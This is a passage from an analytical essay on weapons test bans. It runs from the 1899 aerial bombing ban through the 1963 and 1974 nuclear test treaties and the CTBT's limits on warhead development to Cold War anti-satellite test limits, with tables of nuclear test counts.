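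A test ban would have reached further, because it would have forbidden the exercises, but it would have been easy to evade. Balloonists already carried sandbags as ballast and could have practised aiming with them, while civilian airships provided experience with engines and steering. To slow the bomber's development, governments would have had to restrict flying, much as the Americans who studied a missile test ban in 1958 found that it might require restricting space launches.

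### Banning early or late

Governments have little to lose by banning a weapon early. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that no armed force yet depends on the weapon and few officers have a career interest in defending it. But governments that do not know a weapon's value also want a way out in case it turns out to be high. The 1899 ban gave them two, the time limit and the clause about outsiders. According to the encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Arms Race*, critics of arms control go further and say that rivals agree most easily when they think a weapon is useless.

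Waiting to ban a weapon until its value is clear creates a different problem, because the leading states then have an advantage to protect. The United States had already tested MIRVs when it discussed banning them in 1970. Lawyers drafted detailed rules for air warfare in 1922 and 1923, after the First World War had shown what bombers could do, but the ICRC notes that states never ratified them.

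An expiry clause can help governments agree to a ban, but it makes the ban harder to keep. Under a permanent ban, a government that wants the weapon has to withdraw openly or violate it. Once a temporary ban expires, that government doesn't have to do anything, and the ban's supporters have to win agreement again. In 1907 one country's refusal was enough to deter others from agreeing. Even to end an open-ended moratorium, such as those some states have declared on destructive tests of anti-satellite weapons (ASATs), a government has to announce a change of policy or carry one out.

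The 1899 conference also banned shells designed to spread poison gas, without a time limit. The American naval delegate, Alfred Mahan, objected much as Crozier had, that no such shell was in practical use and nobody knew whether it would be crueller than existing weapons. The others overruled him. The ban was still in force in 1915, but Germany avoided it by releasing gas from canisters instead of shells. The lack of a time limit did not prevent gas warfare, but it meant governments did not have to negotiate the rule again in 1907. Gas is an imperfect comparison, because people had condemned poison weapons since ancient times and had no similar tradition about bombs.

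Scharre and Lamberth think early bans are more likely to last if they focus on what a weapon is intended to do, since its technical details will probably change. Their example is the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, which has held so far. Armies can still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily, so they gave up little by accepting the ban. They would have had to give up far more under a ban on all bombing from the air.

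## Partial nuclear test bans, 1963 and 1974

A partial test ban forbids only some nuclear tests. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 restricted where a state could test, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 restricted how large an underground test could be. Neither limited the number of tests. A test's size is its yield, the energy it releases, measured in kilotons or megatons (thousands or millions of tons of TNT). The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.

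### Fallout and the treaty of 1963

In 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific with a yield of about 15 megatons, though its designers had expected about eight. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, the fallout gave radiation sickness to the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and to people on a nearby atoll. Radioactive rain from a Soviet test also fell on Japan. As scientists found fallout in every region of the world, people began to fear genetic damage, and the UN General Assembly repeatedly called for an end to testing.

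The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union spent eight years trying to agree on a complete ban. Underground tests were the main obstacle, because they can look like small earthquakes on a seismograph. The United States and Britain wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union would accept at most three inspections a year, while the United States insisted on at least seven. In July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed leaving underground tests out, an idea he had rejected the year before. Negotiators then finished the treaty in ten days.

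The 1963 treaty, published in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, prohibits any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, including explosions for peaceful purposes. It allows underground explosions unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state conducting them. The treaty has no end date, but a party can withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. It does not provide for inspections, because each side believed it could detect forbidden tests from outside.

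### The Joint Chiefs' four safeguards

The treaty needed a two-thirds majority in the US Senate, and the senators wanted to hear from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. The Chiefs supported it on four conditions, which became known as the safeguards:

- an extensive and continuing programme of underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories, with enough research to attract and keep good scientists
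- the facilities to resume atmospheric tests promptly
- better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work

President Kennedy promised in writing to carry them out, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

The third safeguard reflected the experience of the Soviet Union's return to testing in 1961. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing in late 1958 under an informal moratorium. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume, and did so two days later. It conducted 59 tests by the end of the year, including one of 50 megatons, the largest nuclear explosion ever. The United States conducted ten in the same period and did not begin a large series in the Pacific until April 1962.

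### Counting the tests

Published totals for the United States vary because Britain tested many of its weapons jointly with the Americans in Nevada. The official list, the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), gives 1,026 American tests and 28 joint ones, or 1,054 in all. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* uses an older edition, which gives 1,030 American tests and 24 joint ones. The table assigns every joint test to the United States, so Britain has 21 tests instead of the usual 45.

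| Country | Atmosphere, space and under water | Underground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 839 | 1,054 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 496 | 715 |
| France | 50 | 160 | 210 |
| China | 23 | 22 | 45 |
| Britain | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| North Korea | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| India | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 528 | 1,528 | 2,056 |

A single test can include several explosions if they happen close together and at almost the same time. Pakistan's six explosions of 1998 therefore count as two tests. The 1,054 American tests involved 1,149 explosions, and the 715 Soviet tests involved 969. Mian's figure of 890 American tests for weapon design is the number of explosions in the official list, so there were probably somewhat fewer separate tests.

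### Whether testing slowed or moved

The next table compares the eight years before 1963 with the eight years after. The Soviet figures come from an official Russian list reproduced by the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website. In 1963 itself, the United States carried out 47 tests and the Soviet Union none.

| Before | US | Soviet | After | US | Soviet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 18 | 6 | 1964 | 47 | 9 |
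| 1956 | 18 | 9 | 1965 | 39 | 14 |
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 1966 | 48 | 18 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 1967 | 42 | 17 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 1968 | 56 | 17 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 1969 | 46 | 19 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 1970 | 39 | 16 |
| 1962 | 98 | 79 | 1971 | 24 | 23 |
| Total | 253 | 203 | Total | 341 | 133 |

The two countries together carried out 456 tests in the first period and 474 in the second, so testing mostly moved underground. American testing did not slow, averaging 42 tests a year before the treaty and 43 after it, excluding the two years without tests.

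The Soviet total fell by a third, but only because the number of tests in 1961–62 had been unusually high. Soviet scientists carried out about 17 tests a year after the treaty, much the same as in 1955–58. The number later rose to 31 in both 1978 and 1979. From 1965 the Soviet Union also used nuclear explosions to dig reservoirs, create underground storage and put out gas-well fires. These projects, and tests of devices for them, made up almost a third of its tests after 1963.

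Yield changed far more than the number of tests. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, estimated in *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* that Soviet tests released about 134 megatons in 1962 and 0.11 megatons in 1964.

### What it cost to test underground

An underground test needs a deep shaft or a tunnel, instruments that can send out their data before the explosion destroys them, and enough fill to hold in the radioactivity. This takes more money and preparation than dropping a bomb from an aircraft. Moving tests underground was easier for the Americans, who had carried out 91 underground tests by the end of 1962, compared with two by the Soviet Union.

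Soviet testing paused from late December 1962 to March 1964. The Nuclear Weapon Archive attributes this partly to the treaty negotiations and partly to preparations for large-scale underground testing. The move underground therefore delayed Soviet designers by at most about 15 months, though testing was slow in the first year after it resumed. They had just completed 138 tests in 16 months and probably had plenty of results to study during the pause.

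Tests of tens of megatons ended, and other very large tests became difficult but remained possible. In 1970 the United States exploded a device of more than one megaton in Nevada, one of the largest tests there. For a still larger test in 1971, it used a shaft more than a mile deep on Amchitka, a remote island off Alaska. The device was the warhead of the Spartan missile, and its yield was just under five megatons. The Soviet Union conducted its largest underground tests at its Arctic site on the islands of Novaya Zemlya.

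The treaty restricted the study of weapon effects more severely. For a test called Diamond Sculls in 1972, engineers built a tapering pipe 2,000 feet long inside a Nevada mountain. Radiation from the explosion travelled down it to chambers 27 feet across, and fast-closing doors then stopped the debris. The U.S. Department of Energy describes this as a way to protect the experiments from impact damage. Engineers could expose equipment to a warhead's radiation, but the chambers were too small for a ship or an airfield.

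Weapon designers also could no longer observe how an explosion high above the earth disturbs radio, radar and electrical systems over a wide area. The United States and the Soviet Union had both studied this in 1962, and NRDC thinks the Soviet tests in space were probably for missile defence. Spartan, also a missile-defence weapon, was meant to destroy incoming warheads above the atmosphere. At Amchitka, its designers could confirm that the warhead worked but could not observe its effects in space.

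### The 150-kiloton threshold

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty prohibited American and Soviet underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same limit to individual peaceful explosions, so that neither side could learn about weapons from a larger explosion it called peaceful. Neither treaty entered into force until December 1990, but each government announced in 1976 that it would observe the limit.

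Prager and Córdova Carrizales (2026), in *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?*, attribute both the 1963 and 1974 treaties to public concern about fallout and the arms race. That explanation fits the first treaty much better, because by 1974 the superpowers' tests were already underground and the public mostly no longer thought about them. Findlay (1992), in *A Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, more convincingly attributes the second treaty to President Nixon's need for an arms control agreement to sign at his Moscow summit.

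The treaty set 31 March 1976 as the start of the limit, almost 21 months after the signing. Both countries used this time for large tests. Between August and October 1975 the Soviet Union set off 11 devices above 150 kilotons at Novaya Zemlya, some of them together in the same tunnel. The United States ran a series of high-yield tests in March 1976, the last month before the deadline.

The threshold then reduced the size of Soviet tests sharply, but not their number.

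| Soviet tests | 1971–75 | 1976–80 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 104 | 131 |
| Total yield | 20.7 megatons | 4.4 megatons |
| Average yield per test | 199 kilotons | 33 kilotons |

The number of tests also understates the number of explosions. Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site, had 24 tests with more than one explosion in 1966–76 and 86 in 1977–89, according to the *General Summary of the Soviet Underground Nuclear Test (UNT) program*, from Columbia University. American testing continued to decline gradually, from 22 tests in 1975 to 20 in 1977.

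The limit made no difference to weapons of 150 kilotons or less, because designers could still test them at full yield. For larger weapons, they had to test parts of the weapon or a reduced-yield version, and calculate how the complete weapon would perform. They could still test the primary of a thermonuclear weapon by itself, which was already common. NRDC reports that 453 of the 715 Soviet tests were below 20 kilotons, and infers that many of them were tests of primaries. A reduced test left some uncertainty about the full yield, which mattered most for a large weapon unlike any the laboratory had tested before.

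The United States still built new high-yield weapons despite that uncertainty. By published estimates, the MX missile of 1986 had warheads of about 300 kilotons, and the larger of the Trident II submarine missile's two warhead types had a yield of about 475 kilotons. The B83 bomb, which entered service in 1983, had a maximum yield of about 1.2 megatons, eight times the threshold. Its designers could still draw on large tests from before 1976.

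FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a summary from the Federation of American Scientists, credits the treaty with reducing the explosive force of new warheads and links this to first-strike capability. Missile accuracy offers another explanation for smaller warheads. The distance at which an explosion produces a given blast pressure grows roughly with the cube root of its yield:

distance ∝ yield^(1/3)

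A missile that lands twice as close to its target needs only about an eighth of the yield to do the same damage, so a 150-kiloton warhead could replace a 1,200-kiloton one. Better guidance gave both countries a reason to build smaller warheads even without a treaty, and neither the threshold nor SALT II restricted guidance improvements. Findlay concludes that the 1974 and 1976 treaties did not appreciably slow the modernisation of nuclear weapons. He also reports the criticism that negotiators set the threshold far too high to seriously affect either country's test programme.

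The limit was also somewhat flexible. According to the Nuclear Museum, the two governments agreed that one or two accidental breaches a year would not count as violations, because designers cannot predict a yield exactly. The Reagan administration still accused Moscow of exceeding the limit, and in 1988 each country measured one of the other's tests in a joint verification experiment.

### Cleaner air and continued innovation

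The 1963 treaty's clearest success was in public health. The Soviet Union had released 220 megatons in 1961 and 1962, almost all of it in the atmosphere. It released about 38 megatons after 1963, and the United States released about the same amount, nearly all of it underground. Radioactive carbon in the air of the northern hemisphere, which testing had almost doubled, began to fall. The benefit was incomplete because some underground tests leaked, and because France and China did not join the treaty and conducted all but four of their 73 atmospheric tests after 1963.

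Weapon innovation continued. American laboratories used underground tests to develop the small warheads for the first MIRVs. The safeguards helped by committing the government to pay for tests and scientists, and made it harder for a later president to let the programme run down. But they were probably not the main reason testing continued. The Soviet government did not have to satisfy a Senate, yet it also built up a large underground programme. Both governments wanted new warheads and could still develop them through underground tests, which the treaty allowed.

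A partial ban can also make a full ban less urgent. Findlay argues that the 1963 treaty reduced public pressure by moving tests out of sight. The threshold treaty later gave opponents of a full ban another way to delay it. He quotes Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, who said in 1989 that time spent discussing how to monitor the threshold made it easier to "stave off demands" for a comprehensive ban.

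The 1963 treaty committed its parties to seek an end to all nuclear tests, and supporters of a full ban could hold them to this. In 1988 six countries, led by Mexico, proposed amending the treaty to cover underground tests as well. Any amendment needed the consent of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. When the parties met in January 1991, the United States said it would block the change, so supporters had to pursue a separate treaty, which governments completed in 1996.

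## The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty as a freeze on warhead development

The CTBT extended the 1963 treaty's test ban to underground explosions. Governments negotiated it from January 1994 to August 1996 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. India would not agree to the text, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to three. The treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. It bans all nuclear explosions, anywhere and for any purpose, but does not limit how many warheads a state may build.

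### The preamble and the American reading

Taken alone, the preamble of the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) describes a freeze on weapon design. Its reasoning is that ending all nuclear explosions will help disarmament by "constraining the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons" and by "ending the development of advanced new types".

The US government read it more narrowly. Its official commentary, the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, accepts that ending explosions will have these effects, but adds that the wording "does not imply that the Treaty prohibits the development of new types". The commentary on Article I, which contains the treaty's basic obligations, lists weapon design, development and production among the work that the United States may still do to keep its arsenal safe and reliable.

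The American reading is hard to fault legally, because Article I forbids only nuclear explosions and the preamble describes the expected effects of ending them. A state that deployed a new warhead without a test explosion would not violate the treaty, although it would disappoint the governments that wanted the ban to end new warhead development.

SALT II classed a missile as new if it differed from existing types by more than five per cent in measures such as length or launch weight. The CTBT does not define a new warhead, so building one is not in itself a breach. If the treaty limits new types at all, it does so because weapon designers and military commanders are unwilling to rely on an untested design.

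### Zero yield and the work that remains legal

Garwin explains that the treaty permits no explosive nuclear yield, not even a milligram's worth. Such a strict rule might matter because, during the moratorium of 1958–61, American scientists carried out 46 experiments with tiny nuclear yields to check whether weapons were safe in accidents, and President Eisenhower decided that these did not count as weapon tests. In August 1995 President Clinton announced that the United States would support a ban with no allowance for tiny yields.

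The negotiators did not define a "nuclear explosion". The American commentary calls a definition unnecessary and probably problematic, and Garwin's examples show why. A large power reactor releases as much energy in a year as about 17 megatons of explosive, but steadily. Laser fusion experiments release their energy extremely fast, from a pellet a few millimetres across inside a strong vessel. A threshold based only on energy would have covered the reactor, and one based only on speed would have covered the fusion experiments.

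The United States instead listed examples of activities it would continue, including computer modelling, laser fusion, research on weapon materials, and experiments that use ordinary explosives to study how those materials behave. Some of these experiments are subcritical, meaning that they use nuclear material but do not reach a self-sustaining chain reaction. American stockpile stewardship, the programme for assessing warheads without nuclear explosions, depends on this work.

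China wanted to keep the right to set off nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. It eventually accepted a clause under which a future review conference may consider allowing them. Any such change needs consensus, so a single state could block it.

The negotiators also rejected a ban on preparing for tests, partly because it would have been hard to define and verify. The United States also opposed it because it wanted to be able to resume testing if it ever left the treaty. In his message to senators, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1997), Clinton promised six safeguards, several of which echoed the Joint Chiefs' conditions of 1963. Senior officials would also certify the arsenal every year. If they could no longer vouch for a critical type of weapon, the president would be ready to withdraw on six months' notice and test it.

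Garwin thought much of the stewardship programme served to preserve the ability to design new weapons in case the ban collapsed. Design teams therefore kept working, although the treaty was meant to constrain what they produced.

### What designers can trust without a test

The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) and the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) examined how far designers could go under the ban. Both came from committees of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. The table combines the reports' judgements with Garwin's.

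| Weapon | State with many past tests | State with few or none |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fission weapon | High confidence | Reasonable confidence |
| Lighter, more efficient fission weapon | High confidence if close to a tested design | Less confidence the more ambitious the design |
| Modified thermonuclear warhead | Likely to succeed within the range of past tests | No well-tested design to modify |
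| New thermonuclear design | Could build it, but without full confidence | Very little confidence |
| Radically new concept, such as the X-ray laser | Out of reach | Out of reach |

The ban therefore does least to stop the crudest weapons. The National Research Council's committee went further than Garwin and concluded that a country with a modest industrial base and no test experience could "confidently" build a simple fission weapon if it had the nuclear material. The committee expected the technical barriers to keep falling as computing became cheaper, and thought obtaining the material was at least as great an obstacle as a test ban.

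The constraint is much tighter for the most powerful weapons. The committee judged that even Russia and China would probably need several multi-kiloton tests before deploying a new type of strategic warhead outside their test experience. A new nuclear state would need tests on that scale for any modern thermonuclear weapon.

How much the treaty restricts an experienced state depends largely on the range of designs it has already tested. According to the National Academy of Sciences, only a small fraction of the warhead designs that the United States tested were identical to the ones it deployed. The laboratories still have records of the rest, so the United States could field a warhead that its designers know well but its armed forces have never had. Pakistan, which set off six explosions on two days, has far fewer tested designs to draw on.

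The ban also leaves most of the roughly 6,000 components in a modern American warhead unrestricted, because it affects only those that produce the nuclear explosion. Engineers can freely test and improve the rest, and such improvements can matter a great deal in war. From 2008 the United States refurbished its W76 submarine warheads and gave them a new fuze that adjusts the height at which the warhead explodes, which compensates for some errors in aim. The new fuze did not change the yield and required no nuclear test. Hans Kristensen and two other analysts estimated in 2017 that it had roughly tripled the ability of American ballistic missiles to destroy hardened targets.

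### Warheads since 1996

France has gone furthest in replacing its warheads. The French weapons complex says the country's newer air-launched warhead, in service since 2009, was the first in the world whose safety and reliability were demonstrated through simulation and laboratory tests. Mian reports that another new warhead, for submarine missiles, was due to enter service in 2016.

A French government paper of 2008, quoted by the National Research Council, explained that France could not guarantee identical copies of its old warheads without nuclear tests, and would replace them with warheads based on a "robust" concept validated in its last test series, in 1995. France thus prepared for the ban by testing the kind of design it would need afterwards. The ban gave French designers a reason to prefer a warhead that tolerated variation to the lightest or most powerful one, but it did not freeze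 their designs.

Britain shows how slow the work can be. In 2013 a government review estimated that a missile warhead would take 17 years, assuming American help with the non-nuclear parts. It estimated that a cruise missile warhead would take about 24 years from 2016, because British designers were less familiar with the task. The review added that a faster programme might be possible at high risk. These figures do not measure the delay due to the ban, because the government published no comparable estimate for a programme with tests, and Britain's small workforce would need time in any case. In 2020 Britain announced that it would replace its current warhead.

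**The United States** has mainly produced variants. In February 2018 the Pentagon asked for a low-yield version of the W76, and a submarine carried the first ones on patrol before the end of 2019. The B61-12 bomb, in production from 2021, replaced several older versions and has a guided tail. The government announced a more powerful variant, the B61-13, in 2023 and completed the first one in 2025. These weapons give commanders new options, so they count towards the innovation tempo even though their nuclear parts come from older designs.

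Two larger American programmes are under way, the W87-1 for a new land-based missile and the W93 for submarines. Officials say the W93's nuclear components draw on deployed and previously tested designs, and that the warhead will need no nuclear test. An earlier plan, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, was also to be certified without testing. Congress stopped funding it in the late 2000s for political and financial reasons, not because of the test ban.

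Mian quotes Rady Ilkaev, scientific director of **Russia's** weapons laboratory at Sarov, who listed among its main activities the creation of new types of warhead "required for new nuclear weapons capabilities". Russia has deployed new missiles and submarines, but outsiders know little about how far their warheads differ from Soviet ones. The ban may also cost Russia money. According to the National Academy of Sciences, Russia remanufactured its warheads about every ten years and would probably have liked longer-lasting ones, but proving a redesign would have required tests above ten kilotons.

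China has expanded its nuclear arsenal without new tests. The 2002 committee thought China could greatly enlarge its arsenal with warhead types it had already tested, though more tests might give it smaller and lighter ones. The Pentagon estimated that China had a stockpile in the low 200s in 2020 and more than 600 warheads four years later.

Pakistan makes the boldest claims relative to its experience. It has deployed slim cruise missiles and a battlefield missile with a range of 60 kilometres. In 2015 Khalid Kidwai, who had run its nuclear programme, spoke of a variety of short-range, low-yield weapons. Mian doubts that these weapons use the same devices Pakistan exploded in 1998, because the missiles did not exist then. He infers that Pakistan is confident it can develop significantly different warheads without testing them. But Pakistan wants to deter India, so its government has reason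 to sound confident whatever its engineers think. It may also accept a higher risk of failure than American commanders would.

### India and North Korea as a comparison

Comparing India with North Korea gives better evidence that tests still matter. India announced in 1998 that it had exploded a thermonuclear device. The 2002 committee noted substantial doubt about this claim and judged that India could make essentially no progress towards stockpiling such weapons without further tests. India has never signed the CTBT, but it declared a testing moratorium in 1998 and has kept to it. Outside experts still argue about whether the device worked.

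North Korea kept testing, and a decade of tests under heavy sanctions enabled it to produce much larger explosions. Its first, in 2006, had a yield of about a kiloton or less. Its sixth test, in September 2017, reached well over 100 kilotons, and the government announced that it had a hydrogen bomb. Some foreign analysts question whether it was a true two-stage weapon, but few doubt that North Korea had become able to produce very large explosions.

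The two countries differ in many ways besides testing. India has more scientists and a larger economy, which ought to have given it the advantage, and its leaders may have felt less need for large warheads. Still, the contrast fits the Academies' view that a state with little experience cannot develop thermonuclear weapons it trusts through laboratory work alone.

### How much the treaty has frozen

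Mian concludes that bringing the treaty into force might not significantly constrain weapons development in any state. States new to nuclear weapons can build simple bombs without tests, and established nuclear states expect to keep designing advanced ones. He thinks controls on nuclear material, or an outright ban on nuclear weapons, would now achieve more.

Supporters believe the treaty does slow warhead development. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet* (2017) argues that nuclear-armed states cannot deploy new models with full confidence without testing them. Garwin expected the ban to "greatly impede" the introduction of new thermonuclear types, since an untested design is a poor substitute for a trusted one.

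The two sides disagree largely because they count different things as new. Mian counts warheads that a state did not have before, and there have been several. Garwin and the Academies are more concerned with designs outside the range of past tests, and no established nuclear power is publicly known to have deployed one since 1996. But Garwin was too optimistic in expecting states to mostly maintain existing types. Mian's evidence is also limited, because much of it consists of plans and official claims, which a state can make without building a warhead.

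The United States built about 65 types of warhead between 1945 and 1990 and has not deployed an entirely new nuclear design since. But the slowdown began before the last American test. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made the plutonium cores, stopped production in 1989 after safety and environmental violations. The Cold War then ended, and in 1991 President George H. W. Bush cancelled new nuclear missiles and the warheads planned for them.

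Designers also had less left to invent. The 2002 committee found that American designs had reached a plateau in the 1970s and early 1980s as they approached physical limits. Designers had explored more exotic weapons, such as ones with enhanced radiation, but none attracted lasting support from the armed services. The later committee also reported that the United States had never turned several advanced concepts into weapons, mainly because the military had no confirmed need for them.

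The ban may therefore have its largest effect on the leading powers in the future. A government that decided it needed a radically new nuclear weapon, perhaps to overcome a new missile defence, would have to test openly or accept a weapon of doubtful value. The ban has probably made little difference to the number of American warhead types since 1996, but it has made it harder for any state to begin another round of fundamental change in warhead design.

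The CTBT does not restrict the flight tests that new missiles and other delivery systems need, so states can still compete on them. Russia has deployed a hypersonic glider, which manoeuvres on its way to the target, and has tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile. These weapons are at most weak evidence that the test ban redirected money from warheads, because missile defence gives Russia a strong reason to want them anyway.

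### Objections from India and from the United States

India had called for a halt to testing as early as 1954, but by 1996 it considered the proposed treaty unequal. It wanted the ban tied to a timetable for eliminating nuclear weapons. Indian negotiators argued that without one, the established nuclear powers could keep their arsenals and continue refining them with computers and laboratories, while other countries gave up the test explosions those powers had already used.

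The test counts support much of this complaint. By 1996, the United States had conducted over 1,000 tests and India had conducted one. The 2002 committee expected further tests to help other countries relatively more than the United States, and thought India and Pakistan could improve far more than Russia or China from the same number of tests. The committee presented this as a benefit of the ban for American security. For the same reason, Indian officials thought the treaty would make a temporary lead permanent.

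France and China also improved their positions shortly before the ban, with France testing until January 1996 and China until that July. The committee thought it likely that China had by then tested a warhead suitable for its new mobile missiles. Many countries without nuclear weapons preferred to freeze the existing inequality rather than face a larger competition, so India's complaint does not show that the ban was bad for everyone else.

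American opponents had almost the reverse fear, sometimes called disarmament by decay. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* summarises their argument that each repair makes a warhead slightly different from the tested version, and that these changes add up until nobody can be sure the warhead will work. Opponents also hold that new threats will require new weapons, which will need tests. The reliability argument is older than the treaty. Herbert York, who led the American side in test-ban talks in 1979–80, recalled opponents insisting then that only occasional full tests could show that old weapons still worked.

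Explosive tests had never done much to keep old weapons working, which weakens the argument that the arsenal would decay without them. According to the 2002 committee, the United States exploded about one stockpile weapon a year in the last decade of testing. Nearly all of these weapons were newly made, so the tests mainly checked production. Inspectors looked for ageing by taking weapons apart, which they can still do. Both committees judged that the country could maintain its arsenal without explosions if it paid for the work.

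In *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, Robinson, Foster and Scheber (2012), speaking at a Heritage Foundation event, disputed the later report. Robinson and Foster had both directed American weapons laboratories. However, more than thirty years after the last American test, no annual review has led a president to declare that a weapon needed testing. That record is reassuring, but it is only indirect evidence that every warhead would work, since it reflects officials' continued confidence.

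The opponents are more persuasive when they argue that designers who never see a design through to completion may leave, and that their successors may lack practical knowledge that nobody wrote down. The 2002 committee thought the lack of new weapons programmes was a bigger obstacle to recruitment than the lack of tests. In 2015 Congress passed a law requiring the laboratories to keep practising every stage of weapon design, including prototyping. The ban was meant to discourage new designs, but it has given the laboratories an argument for continuing to produce them to maintain their skills. Mian calls such work "technological shadow-boxing", disconnected from any clear military need.

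### The treaty's status in December 2026

The CTBT has not entered into force because it needs ratification by all 44 states listed in an annex, and nine ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position.

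Support elsewhere is nearly universal. *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, reports 188 signatures. Recent counts put ratifications at 178 or 179.

By the official method of counting, states have carried out ten nuclear tests since the treaty opened for signature, compared with an average of about 40 a year before that. India and Pakistan each conducted two, and North Korea conducted six, including the most recent, in September 2017. None of the three countries had signed the treaty.

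The restraint came under new pressure on 30 October 2025, when President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons testing to begin "on an equal basis" with other countries. He did not make clear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile test flights, which the United States already conducted regularly. Three days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests under discussion would not involve nuclear explosions. On 5 November President Putin told Russian officials to draw up proposals on possible preparations for nuclear tests.

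The dispute continued through 2026. Washington accused Russia and China of secret low-yield tests, which both deny. In August, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that any resumption of nuclear testing could set off reciprocal tests and an arms race (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states’ refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). In October, Kimball said that no state was openly violating the treaty, and by early December none had openly resumed explosive testing.

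Since New START expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia have also been free to put more warheads of existing types on their missiles, which requires no nuclear tests. This is a much quicker way to enlarge a force than designing a new warhead. The 2002 committee expected limited capacity to make plutonium cores to be the main obstacle to building more American weapons of tested designs.

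A return to testing would probably help the United States less than its rivals. The agency that runs the American weapons laboratories has estimated that it would need six to ten months to prepare a simple test and two to three years for a fully instrumented one. Designers could therefore learn little from the first explosion, which might serve mainly as a political signal. China has conducted only 45 tests, compared with about a thousand by the United States, so it would have more to learn from new ones. India could settle the doubts about its thermonuclear design.

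## Bans on testing anti-satellite and missile-defence weapons

Anti-satellite weapons (ASATs) and missile-defence interceptors both have to find a fast-moving object in space and either hit it or explode next to it. Governments have limited tests of both, but seldom under the same agreement, so engineers barred from one kind of test could often learn much the same from the other.

The first American ASATs carried nuclear warheads. The Army kept some on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific from 1963, and the Air Force had others on Johnston Island from 1964. The 1963 test ban stopped both services from exploding warheads in space but allowed them to fly the missiles unarmed. The weapons needed little accuracy, but scientists came to realise that a nuclear explosion in orbit would also damage American satellites. The Air Force shut down the Johnston Island site in 1975.

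### Soviet tests and the 1983 moratorium

The Soviet Union chose a weapon with an ordinary explosive. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A History of Anti-Satellite Programs* (2012) describes a 1.4-tonne co-orbital interceptor, which entered the same orbit as its target, approached it by radar and sprayed it with shrapnel. Crews could launch it only when the target's orbit passed over the launch site, which meant an average wait of six hours. According to Stein's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026), Soviet planners saw destroying American satellites as part of the opening of a nuclear war.

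*Unmanned Space Programs Activities* counts 20 tests of this weapon between 1968 and the end of 1983. The first series ended in 1971, and the Soviet Union declared the weapon operational in 1973. It tested the weapon four times each in 1976 and 1977, then about once a year until 1982. The later tests widened the range of altitudes the weapon could reach, from 230–1,000 kilometres to 150–1,600, and cut the approach to a single orbit. Attempts to add infrared and optical sensors probably failed.

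American and Soviet negotiators discussed ASAT limits in three rounds of talks in 1978 and 1979. *ASAT Arms Control*, a 1985 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, attributes their limited progress to the fact that the Soviet weapon was already in service, while the potentially better American one had never flown. A short moratorium would have stopped Soviet tests while American engineers continued development on the ground, but a permanent ban might have left the United States behind for good. Proposals to stop missile tests in 1960 and MIRV tests in 1970 had raised the same problem of timing. The talks lapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

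In August 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, told visiting US senators that he was ready to eliminate existing ASATs and ban new ones. President Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) five months earlier. Some American experts thought Moscow mainly wanted to obstruct it, while others thought the offer was propaganda. The draft treaty that followed would also have banned military uses of crewed spacecraft. Washington was unlikely to accept this, because it used the Space Shuttle to launch military satellites.

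Andropov also declared a moratorium on Soviet ASAT launches for as long as other countries refrained from "stationing in outer space anti-satellite systems of any type". The new American weapon was launched from an aircraft and never entered orbit, so Moscow could keep its moratorium even after the United States tested the weapon. The Soviet Union gave up little by making this promise, since it already had a working ASAT and had been testing it only about once a year.

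### The F-15 missile and the Solwind test

The American weapon, the ASM-135, was a two-stage missile that an F-15 fighter launched in a steep climb. In space, the missile released a small homing vehicle, which steered with an infrared sensor and 64 tiny rockets and destroyed its target by crashing into it. The aircraft could fly to a suitable launch point instead of waiting for the target to pass over a base, and the attack took much less time than the Soviet method.

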